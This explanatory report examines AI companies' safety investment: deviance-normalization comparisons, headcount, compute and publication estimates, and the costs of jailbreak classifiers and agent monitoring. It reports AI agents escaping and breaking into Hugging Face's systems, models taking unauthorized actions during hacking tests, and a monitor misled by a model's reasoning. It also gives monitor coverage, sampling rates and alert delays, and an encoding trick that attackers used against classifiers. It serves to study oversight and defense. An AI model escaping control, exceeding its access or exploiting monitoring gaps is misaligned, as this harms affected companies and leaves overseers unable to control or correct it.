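*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organizations behind three disasters: Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, faulty sensor data caused flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The paper identifies four mechanisms and looks for each in AI.

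| Mechanism | Past example | Evidence offered from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's launch schedule; Boeing's race with Airbus | Competition between companies, and between the US and China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles that returned despite O-ring damage | Trust in good test scores and uneventful releases |
| Information that never reaches decision-makers | Informal workarounds at Three Mile Island | Safety researchers who resigned, saying that products came first |
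| Weak independent oversight | Boeing employees who did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Companies that write and enforce their own safety frameworks |

The right-hand column contains less direct evidence than the middle one. For instance, Barkett and colleagues say that people who argue for caution at AI companies now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. They cite, among other sources, Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of an AI race, which describes incentives, not what happened in any company's launch meeting. They also cite the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident would count as normalization only if staff had seen smaller warning signs beforehand and come to accept them.

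Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot offer a smoking gun". One would also expect resignations and revised safety policies at companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) covers more disasters and draws six lessons from them. Organizations underestimate risks, reward the wrong things, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users. One of the paper's examples closely resembles a known fix left undone. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later as rates rose.

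Their evidence from technology companies includes a former Meta employee's testimony that the company ignored its own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. They also state that AI developers in general put shipping before reducing risks and don't let safety reviewers veto a release, but they give no company records to support this. Some companies' safety frameworks do provide for a pause, on paper.

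Kroll and colleagues also describe a case in which software companies resisted the pressure to ship. Many large online services have a team responsible for reliability and an "error budget", the amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company delays new features. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but then have to go through a formal review.

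An error budget is a kind of release gate, so technology companies know how to run one. But error budgets limit downtime, which is easy to measure and quickly costs the company money. It is harder to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

### How far the comparison holds

Researchers who study AI regulation often borrow from nuclear power and aviation, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes them as quite optimistic about doing so. There are at least three reasons for caution.

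Researchers chose these cases because they ended in disaster. Many other organizations took the same shortcuts without an accident, and nobody investigates them in the same detail. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in every industry it covered, from oil to health care, but studies that apply a concept are likely to find it.

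*Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) offers an explanation of why disaster is rare. In its mathematical model, a company splits its effort between current revenue and its long-term health. Above a certain threshold, the company can cut long-term investment in a bad quarter and recover later. Below the threshold, each cut reduces revenue, which forces another cut, until the company fails. If this is right, most neglect will do little lasting damage, and an unused safeguard doesn't mean a disaster is coming. But a company can have a good record and still be close to the threshold.

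AI products also change much faster than aircraft or reactors. A company that replaces its model every few months has less time to get used to a particular flaw. But its tests go out of date sooner, and each uneventful release is evidence about a model it will soon replace, whereas NASA's uneventful launches were at least evidence about a booster design it was still flying.

The best argument against the comparison is probably that developers can patch software. An AI company can update a classifier for all its users within hours, whereas nobody could replace Challenger's O-rings in flight. The company can also learn a lot from small failures before a large one happens. This works well for frequent, visible and reversible harms, but it doesn't help once a thief has copied a model's weights. Frequent patching can also create false confidence, as it did at NASA, where engineers fixed the boosters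 after each incident and took the next safe flight as proof that the fix had worked.

AI companies can add that they understand these dangers much better than NASA or Boeing did. They employ safety teams and publish research on how their own models fail. Barkett and colleagues grant this, but argue that awareness won't prevent drift if the same managers are responsible for both safety and launch dates.

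### Telling drift from a deliberate choice

A company that leaves a safeguard unused may have knowingly traded safety for speed. Internal records are the best way to find out. If the trade was deliberate, they should show that someone with authority considered the safeguard, compared its cost with the likely harm, and rejected it. Vaughan cites documents in which Ford executives compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with a monetary value for the deaths the redesign would prevent.

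In a capability trap, the safeguard stays on a to-do list, though nobody has rejected it. Maintenance hours fall before each launch and don't recover afterward, often without managers knowing. Drift would appear as small changes by several teams, with nobody tracking which safeguards still worked. Normalization would appear as repeated risk assessments of the same flaw, with the acceptable level of risk rising after each uneventful release. Staff would also say, even in private, that they think the model is safe.

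Deliberate trade-offs may be less common than critics assume. Vaughan reports that a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. But companies may differ from public bodies, and executives who fear lawsuits may avoid writing these calculations down. The explanations can also overlap. A company might knowingly skip a test once to meet a deadline, see nothing go wrong, and never think about the test again.

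Outsiders rarely see internal records, so Barkett and colleagues suggest studying how companies revise their public safety policies. Revisions that follow new safety findings would point to learning, while loosening the rules after a rival's launch would point to normalization. However, a company could also loosen its rules as a deliberate trade-off. The timing of revisions may also be hard to interpret, because a company often learns the most about a model's risks just when it is under the most pressure to release it.

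## Counts of the staff, computing power and publications devoted to safety

AI companies publish little about how they divide their staff, compute and money. Outsiders have estimated safety's share from LinkedIn profiles, paper titles and financial documents, and in September 2026 Anthropic released its own figure for safety's share of compute. Most counts of staff and compute put safety below 10%, but they differ in what they include as safety and what they compare it with.

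### People

In March 2026, the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. These staff made up about 3.4 percent of the four companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. The columnist Parmy Olson had asked Glass.ai to investigate after the companies declined to give her their own numbers, and she published the result in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026).

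According to Olson's column, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", people who took part in bug bounties (schemes that pay for reports of flaws), and safety "fellows" on temporary contracts. It also defined safety work broadly, counting efforts to keep AI tools secure and protect users' mental health as well as alignment.

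Some of these choices make the count too high, since a bug hunter or a temporary fellow isn't a permanent member of a safety team. But Glass.ai will have missed employees who have no public profile, or whose profile gives only a general title. Outsiders can't tell which error is larger, so the exact figure is unreliable. The conclusion that safety staff are a small minority is more reliable, because even if Glass.ai found only a third of them, their true share would be about 10 percent.

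OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide better ones. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. That may be true, but if the figure was even roughly right, the move of more than 100 people to safety work that Anthropic announced in November 2026 would be a very large increase.

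The 11,000 employees also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and 28 percent of OpenAI's, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research jobs made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Openings are a poor guide to current staff, because one listing can lead to ten hires or none. But hiring hundreds of salespeople lowers the safety team's share of staff even if nobody leaves the team.

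Comparing safety staff only with researchers gives a much higher share. If a fifth of the 11,000 employees were researchers, the 373 safety staff would equal 17 percent of them. That would somewhat overstate the share of researchers who work on safety, since some of the 373 don't do research.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most recent worldwide estimate, estimates that about 600 people work in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical safety work, inside and outside companies. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. Technical research therefore doubled in three years, or grew about 26 percent a year, while non-technical work grew fivefold. The combined 1,100 would equal about a fifth of the staff of Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the blogger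 Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

This count probably misses people too, since large companies may have many employees who work on safety some of the time. The author's estimate of the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 also rose from under 50 to over 100 between the two versions, which suggests that each count misses people who are found later. The total is also hard to reconcile with the Glass.ai figure. If both were right and used the same definition, four companies would employ about a third of everyone in the field, or more than 60 percent of the technical researchers. More likely, Glass.ai counted security staff and others whom the worldwide estimate left out.

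### Safety work outside safety teams

Anthropic also told Olson that safety was embedded across all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". Google DeepMind gave a similar answer. If they are right, any count based on job titles will miss much of the safety work.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give this argument some support. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that some experiments with its Astra class of models continued between July 20 and August 6, with most of their compute used to test safety and security improvements. Research teams also had to rebuild their workflows for a more restricted environment. A LinkedIn search would have found hardly any of this work. Embedded staff can also install the improvements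 they build, which separate safety teams often can't do.

But outsiders can't check the claim, because they can't easily tell whether employees who share responsibility for safety spend any time on it. Employees can also easily drop part-time safety duties before a launch, as happened with maintenance work in the capability trap. The companies could settle much of this by publishing the hours their staff spend on safety. If 2,000 engineers each spent 5 percent of their time on it, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time people, which would almost double Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic.

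Headcount is also a poor measure of what people achieve. In the version of the column that Mint ran, Olson points out that one person wrote most of the 84-page "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, and treats this as a sign of low investment. But Olson also mentions that about a dozen people at DeepMind did most of the protein-folding research that led to a Nobel Prize.

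Counting security and content moderation as safety, along with instruction-following, can change the result more than any error in the search. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 150 study alignment, dangerous abilities and interpretability (how models work internally). Adding other groups one at a time gives these shares:

| Group added to the count | People in the group | Running total | Share of staff |
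|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 150 | 150 | 3% |
| Training models to follow instructions | 200 | 350 | 7% |
| Protecting computers and model weights | 150 | 500 | 10% |
| Moderating content and handling abuse | 250 | 750 | 15% |

Including content moderation can also make a large difference to counts of safety staff at real companies. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous analysis of job listings, found 58 trust-and-safety roles at OpenAI in May 2026. That was roughly 9 percent of the company's openings, compared with the 7 percent that Denain and Hutcheson found for all research in March. The comparison is loose because the two analyses sort jobs differently.

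Which groups to count depends on the harm in question. The count should include security staff if the concern is theft of a model's weights, but the number of content moderators is nearly irrelevant to whether a company could control a model that resisted oversight.

### Publications

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of each company's publications that are about safety. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate, from the titles alone, how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety publications changed over time.

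Finke's method loses information by rounding. If ten posts each had a 40 percent chance of being about safety, it would count none of them, although about four probably were.

Anthropic's share of safety publications fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone comparing it with OpenAI only by current output might rank the two companies equally.

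So few posts are weak evidence for that conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one would change that year's safety share by about 17 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for Anthropic. In a later version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, posted to a discussion forum, Finke added that the confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

Readers there pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program hadn't searched, so at least part of the apparent decline may come from where the company puts its posts. Finke agreed to include the site in a second version. Finke had also suggested that Anthropic's product teams might be publishing more than before.

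Safety's share of published papers is also hard to compare between companies. DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main language models and can publish it freely, which lowers safety's share of its papers. Companies also rarely publish the methods that make their best models more capable, which raises safety's share. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers, who publish 20 papers a year, and 80 capability researchers, who publish 10. Safety researchers are then a fifth of the researchers but produce two-thirds of the papers. If the company let its capability researchers publish 40 papers a year, safety's share would fall to a third with the same staff.

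Finke expected successful capability research to be published after about six months, but a commenter replied that companies hardly ever release it. If the commenter is right, publication shares can't measure how a company divides its research effort, however carefully the papers are classified, and are better evidence of what the company wants outsiders to read.

### Money

Financial documents contain firmer numbers, but for broader categories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and its figures for the Chinese companies from documents they published when they went public.

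| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | Included in staff | 27% | 15% |

None of them lists safety as a separate line. A safety researcher's salary would fall under staff, the researcher's experiments under research compute, and the cost of running a safety classifier under inference, so even someone with the complete accounts in this form couldn't calculate the safety budget.

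*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. A safety team that wants more chips is therefore mostly competing with other experiments, and the company could give it many more without taking any from final training runs.

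In September 2026, Reuters reviewed a draft prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. The draft didn't disclose how much the company spent on safety research, The Indian Express reported in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In it, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so these statements carry more weight than a blog post would, although lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in such documents.

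Anthropic filed the public version of its IPO documents on October 26, and the costs reported from it are also totals. They include $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

The draft did show that outside estimates can be far off. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went to compute and infrastructure. That left about $5.3 billion for everything else, whereas Epoch AI had estimated $2.9 billion. Epoch AI had warned that its figures for Anthropic were somewhat speculative.

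### Anthropic's figure for compute

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development in one week, July 13 to 20, went to safety. Anthropic counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation as safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). For research that AI agents carried out, safety's share was 12 percent.

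Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute that helped safety and capabilities equally as capability work, and so called the figures conservative. The size of the undercount depends on how much compute served both purposes. For example, if it was 10 percent of the total, assigning half of it to safety would raise safety's share from 6 percent to 11 percent, and assigning all of it would raise the share to 16 percent.

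The total leaves out the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute would be lower than this figure. The figure also covers only one week, and a large training run or a burst of safety tests before a release could change the share a great deal.

Anthropic may have spent roughly $360 million on compute for safety in the third quarter of 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The estimate assumes that 60 percent of that went to research, as in Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, and that 6 percent of the research compute went to safety. The real amount may be lower, because customers' use of Claude has grown enormously and has probably reduced the research share. Still, Anthropic may have spent more on compute for safety in those three months than MiniMax spent in total over nine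 months.

Testing whether safety is keeping pace with capabilities requires the same measurement at several dates. Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. It also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

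### Whether people, ideas or compute are scarcest

Money is probably not the tightest limit on safety work at Anthropic. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes from the filing. Safety researchers' salaries are high but small compared with the cost of chips. Axios reported in *Help wanted* (2026) that OpenAI advertised a job for a specialist in biological and chemical risks with a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. A hundred people at the top of that range would cost $44.5 million a year before shares and bonuses, or about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic now spends annually on compute and infrastructure.

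How scarce compute is for safety research depends on how the company allocates it. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of research compute from 6 to 12 percent, all other research would lose only about 6.4 percent of its compute. That loss would matter in a close race, but no physical limit prevents the change.

Chips also don't go to safety when capability work slows down. On August 7, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent during the following week, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI attributes this to compute keeping its value and researchers finding other uses for it. A safety team would therefore need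 its own allocation to benefit from a pause.

People may be the tightest limit on safety research because there are so few technical safety researchers, perhaps 600 worldwide in 2025, and new ones take time to train. However, AI agents are changing this quickly. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

OpenAI added up the running time of all agents, including those started by other agents, and divided it by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the result is equivalent to 24.8 hours of running time for each human workday, often from several agents at once. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails counts as much as one that succeeds, so the result doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people.

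AI agents make headcounts a less informative measure of the labor devoted to safety. Suppose a company has 10 safety researchers and 90 other employees. Each of the other employees runs 3.1 agent-workdays a day, but each safety researcher gets only enough compute for one. If an agent's workday counted the same as a person's, safety would have 10 percent of the staff but only about 5 percent of the labor.

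The cost of running agents is also becoming comparable to researchers' pay. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use, now uses more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay, and one at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Epoch AI found that this spending had recently doubled about every month. A company that hires more safety researchers without giving them agents will get less and less for its money, relative to its other teams. In the week Anthropic measured, safety's share of the research compute used by its agents was twice safety's share of all its research compute.

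Agents may also help with ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude-based agents an unsolved safety problem. The agents designed the experiments themselves, and Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one they could recover. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, two human researchers had recovered 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong one 80, the humans would have reached about 65 and the agents about 79.

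The result is striking, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the findings didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Many safety problems have no reliable score. For example, researchers can't easily grade an agent's method for detecting a model's hidden aims, because they would need to know those aims already. Capability work has many more tests with clear answers, so agents could speed it up more than safety work even if both received the same compute.

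OpenAI's data also suggest that people still provide most of the direction for its agents' work. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck, and thinks compute may become more important as other limits ease.

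The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a safety experiment takes six days to program, two to run and two to review. If agents cut the programming to half a day, the total would fall from 10 days to 4.5. Even with instant programming, the experiment would still take 4 days, and only more compute or faster review could reduce that.

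Most likely, compute is becoming the tightest limit on safety work that AI agents can do and researchers can score, while experienced people remain the limit on choosing problems and judging results. Better evidence exists but is not public. METR, which tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and reported that it had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

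## Measurements of what safety techniques cost to run

The safety tax can include compute, delay, wrongly refused requests and lost performance, but few techniques impose all of these. A safety classifier uses compute and sometimes wrongly refuses requests, but it runs alongside the main model and so doesn't affect its reasoning. Safety training changes the model itself, which may make it worse at mathematics but adds little to the cost of each answer.

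The company pays for the compute that safety techniques use, while users put up with the resulting delays and wrong refusals. The company may notice these problems only when users complain or leave.

### Classifiers against jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's defense against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another checks the response as the main model writes it and can stop the response at any point.

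To train the classifiers, the team wrote a "constitution", a list of rules for what is and isn't allowed. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of examples of allowed and disallowed text, including translated, paraphrased and disguised ones.

The prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product.

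For the improved version, the team switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, described many more kinds of harmless content in the constitution, and reset the thresholds for blocking. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. The classifiers increased inference compute by 23.7 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

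That version covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same method to biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well, the rate of wrong refusals was about 1.74 percent. The rate therefore depends heavily on how many dangers a company wants to cover. The classifiers also wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than ordinary ones, so a chemistry student could find the product annoying even if most users notice nothing.

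Measurements of delay are harder to find. Sharma and colleagues required low delay, so their output classifier judges answers before they are finished. If it waited for the whole answer, a user might look at an empty screen for 20 seconds. But the headline figures they report cover only compute and refusals.

Sharma and colleagues called the system practical to deploy with its 23.7 percent compute overhead. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same overhead and refusal rate had limited the earlier system's viability. Both teams worked at Anthropic and shared several members, and each had a reason to present its own system favorably.

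### How Anthropic reduced the cost

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the defense's two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the model's answer together with the prompt. Attackers had learned to get answers in code, for instance by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run, and attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

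The team then put a cheaper classifier in front of the larger one. It costs about a third as much to run, reads all traffic, and passes about 10 percent of it to the larger classifier. If reading all traffic with the larger classifier costs 100, the cheaper one costs 33 and the larger one now costs 10, for a total of 43. The cheaper classifier can raise false alarms often, because they lead to a closer look rather than a refusal. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. Much of that reduction came from the newer models and software, since the updated larger classifier alone cost a third as much as the old one.

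The largest reduction in computation came from reusing activations, the millions of internal values that the main model already computes as it writes. A linear probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 27B as an illustration. A probe on that model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

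In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores, which works better than using either detector alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Compute (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
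|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier in front | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe in front | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the older design. If the older design added 23.7 percent to inference compute, as in 2025, the final one would add about 0.8 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the systems in the two papers guarded different models. A hypothetical company that spends $2 billion a year on serving customers would pay about $17 million a year for the final system, instead of $474 million for the older one.

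Most of the fall in refusals came from something other than the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of 2025, but when they rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent of requests. Even at 0.05 percent, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them, though some of those would come from actual attackers.

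The evidence on security is good but limited. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, so finding a second would have doubled the measured rate. The team also tested refusals by running the system in the background on a month of real traffic, which can't show how users would react to being refused.

Even so, a company that runs its own model can no longer cite compute as a reason for leaving out this kind of classifier. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a better excuse, because a probe needs access to the model's activations, which the provider usually doesn't share.

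### Monitoring a company's own training and testing

Anthropic's classifiers screen conversations for one kind of misuse. Monitoring AI agents for their own misbehavior takes more compute, because an agent can work for hours and a reviewer has to follow its reasoning and actions. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of inference.

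In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to much more of its training and testing. It had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. It covers all inference with tools for Astra, a more capable model.

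In the system's first stage, detectors similar to Anthropic's probes inspect the model's activations at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute the further a case goes. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

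OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, monitoring would use 2 percent of a company's total compute if it covered 10 percent of that total, 6 percent if it covered 30 percent, and 16 percent if it covered 80 percent.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out its bill. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers. 6 percent is also the share of research compute that Anthropic gave to all its safety work in the week it measured. Monitoring that used another 6 percent could roughly double such a company's safety spending on compute.

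OpenAI's 20 percent figure also applies only to inference. During reinforcement learning, some chips run inference to generate the model's attempts at a task, and others use the results to update the model. Because the figure excludes the updates, monitoring a whole training run takes less than 20 percent of the run's compute.

### Why stages save compute

The cost of a two-stage system is easy to calculate. If the cheap detector costs *a* percent of the compute it watches, the expensive reviewer costs *b* percent, and the detector passes on a fraction *f* of the activity, the total is

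a + f × b

Suppose the detector costs 0.5 percent to run on all activity and the reviewer would cost 50 percent. If the detector sends 2 percent of activity to the reviewer, the total cost is 0.5 + 0.02 × 50, or 1.5 percent.

At these prices, the detector would have to send 39 percent of activity to the later stages for the total to reach 20 percent. OpenAI's later stages must either be expensive or run on a lot of its activity, and changes it described in October 2026 suggest that the amount of activity is now at least part of the explanation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and its staff's traffic on its coding agent Codex, skip the cheap detectors and go straight to an AI reviewer, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.

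OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the detectors did not flag. In the example, this would raise the reviewer's share from 2 percent to 6.9 percent and the total cost from 1.5 percent to about 4 percent. The random sample is expensive but sensible, because without it the reviewer would never see what the detector misses, and staff would have no good way to learn how much that is. If the detector catches 90 percent of bad behavior and the reviewer recognizes 90 percent of what it sees, the two stages together catch 81 percent. OpenAI is still assessing whether its detectors catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language article on the system.

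Companies can also save money by sampling transcripts without a detector. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed transcripts of internal use after the fact, with monitors weaker than the models they watched, and read only 0.2 percent of some traffic. At the example's prices, that would cost 0.1 percent. A 0.2 percent sample has a 1 in 500 chance of catching a problem confined to one transcript. If the problem is spread over 1,300 transcripts, roughly the number that the agents in the Hugging Face incident left, the sample has a 93 percent chance of including at least one. Sampling can therefore find widespread problems cheaply, but it is a poor way to stop a single dangerous act. Anthropic's lightly sampled traffic included incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions during hacking tests.

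Using more compute doesn't always make a monitor better. Diario TI reports that METR found that, in one incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, a monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it couldn't. The reasoning may have persuaded the monitor that the actions were justified.

OpenAI's monitoring mostly avoids delay by letting agents continue while the reviewers work. If an agent took 300 actions and waited two seconds for approval each time, the task would take 10 minutes longer. But because agents don't wait, the alarm comes after the act. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, the monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, Diario TI reports. That would have been more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. In September, the monitors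 detected a real escape within 15 minutes. This is fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring again, and now covers its most capable models in most internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This increases the share of compute that is monitored, though the cost per unit may be lower for ordinary customer use than for training runs.

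### Lost performance

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a simple definition of this part of the safety tax. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterward, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

The tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative, and zero otherwise. A model whose score on a mathematics test falls from 80 percent to 76 percent has a tax of 4 percentage points.

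In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues measured such drops in models that received reasoning training and then safety training. The reasoning training made the models less safe. The safety training made them safer again but lowered their accuracy across three reasoning benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues compared two sets of safety examples: SafeChain, which contains safe answers with written-out reasoning, and DirectRefusal, which contains plain refusals. DirectRefusal made the models safer than SafeChain did, but reduced their reasoning accuracy more. The researchers also suspected that examples resembling a model's own writing would do less damage. SafeChain's examples came from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so they looked at its effect on DeepSeek-32B. SafeChain reduced harmful answers less in that model than in others. This evidence suggests that a company can choose how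 much reasoning accuracy to give up, but gets less safety when it gives up less.

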